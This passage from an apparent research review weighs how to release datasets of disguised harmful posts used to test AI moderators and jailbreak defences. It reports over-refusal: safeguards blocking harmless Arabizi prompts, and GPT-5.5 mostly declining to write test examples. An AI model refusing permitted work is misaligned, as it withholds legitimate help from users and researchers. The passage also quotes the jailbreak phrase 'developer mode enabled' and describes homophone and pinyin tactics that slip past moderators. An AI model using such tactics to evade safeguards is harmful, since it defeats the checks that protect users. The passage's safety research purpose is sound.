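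Some well-known tactics have stopped working. Hussain found that ChatGPT often refused requests containing familiar jailbreak phrases such as "developer mode enabled", and four Chinese chatbots blocked a question about "May 35th". But these phrases were popular among users, so they may have been blocked even if researchers had never catalogued them. To measure the effect of cataloguing, someone would have to compare published terms with equally popular unpublished ones.

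Another objection is that safeguards trained on a minority group's coded speech may block the group's harmless posts more often. The best test would compare how often the same safeguard wrongly blocks posts from different groups. Llama 3 8B often refused harmless Arabizi prompts, but this supports the objection only indirectly, because Zbib and colleagues had trained it on harmful examples in standard Arabic alone.

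Jiang and colleagues found with WildJailbreak that harmless examples in the training data can prevent much of this over-refusal. But collecting such examples from a small community would mean using even more of its members' writing.

### Fraud and dissent in the same disguise

None of the five categories in *EvoHarmBench* is political, so its data exposes no dissidents and mostly helps platforms remove posts that other users had reported. But political complaints can use the same homophones as gambling adverts, so a detector built to catch the adverts might also catch the complaints.

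The risk that a censor will repurpose a moderation tool depends on how the tool works. A fine-tuned model that has memorised disguised gambling terms may not recognise political ones. The homophone matching in *Breaking the Cloak!* is easier to repurpose, because a censor could replace its list of toxic words with political names. LLM moderators that follow a written policy are just as adaptable. Leaving political posts out of a dataset protects the people who wrote them, but it doesn't prevent others from using the resulting tools against political speech.

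Distinguishing harm from dissent also requires judgment. In the "public and political safety" category of *CSSBench*, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier labeled about 32% of the best models' answers to disguised questions as unsafe. A developer outside China would need to check whether each of those answers was harmful or merely politically unwelcome before training a model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues, however, included indirect political questions among the harmless prompts that a model should answer, which helps reveal excessive blocking.

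### Ways to limit harm from release

Researchers can publish types of tactics and their frequencies without publishing any posts. Readers learn nothing about any one writer from the counts of each type of replacement in PCR-ToxiCN, but a tester could use those counts to generate examples in the same proportions. This works fairly well for pinyin and split characters, though the generated examples lack the context and combinations of tactics in real posts. It works badly for slang, because a tester who knows that 10% of posts contain code words still doesn't know what the words are.

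Delaying release makes a test less current. After a year's delay, the JailbreakHub prompts would have been a poor test of GPT-3.5, because its later version resisted most of them. Delay matters less for training data, since Piet and colleagues' detector aged slowly. Protecting a community's slang takes a long delay, because established terms can keep their meaning for months. Waiting also may not make a political post safe for its writer.

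Controlled access preserves the most realism because approved researchers can work with the original posts, but fewer people can check the results. Jian and colleagues plan to make applicants promise to use the material only for defence. This is hard to enforce, and the database on the Baidu server shows how easily private data can leak.

Their paper is also inconsistent about what they will release. In the abstract they promise the full data, but in the ethics section they say both that they will withhold the raw posts and that the released benchmark contains anonymised texts. If they release only the rewriting program, they will protect the writers more than the platforms, because posts rewritten by the program succeeded about twice as often as the originals.

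As a stricter option, the team that holds the posts could test other people's models and publish only the scores. The test would remain realistic, but outside developers couldn't examine the posts their models missed, so the faults would be harder to fix.

Synthetic stand-ins protect writers better if they don't copy distinctive phrases, but they can lose the disguise. For example, a paraphrase of the RedNote comment "This building is sheltered from the wind" would destroy the insult, which depends on the sound of those exact words. A language model may also replace the writers' habits with its own, or it may decline to write the examples, as GPT-5.5 mostly did in *EvoHarmBench*. Before releasing stand-ins, researchers could privately run the same moderators on them and on the real posts, then compare the miss rates for each tactic. A large difference would mean that the stand-ins were a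 poor substitute.
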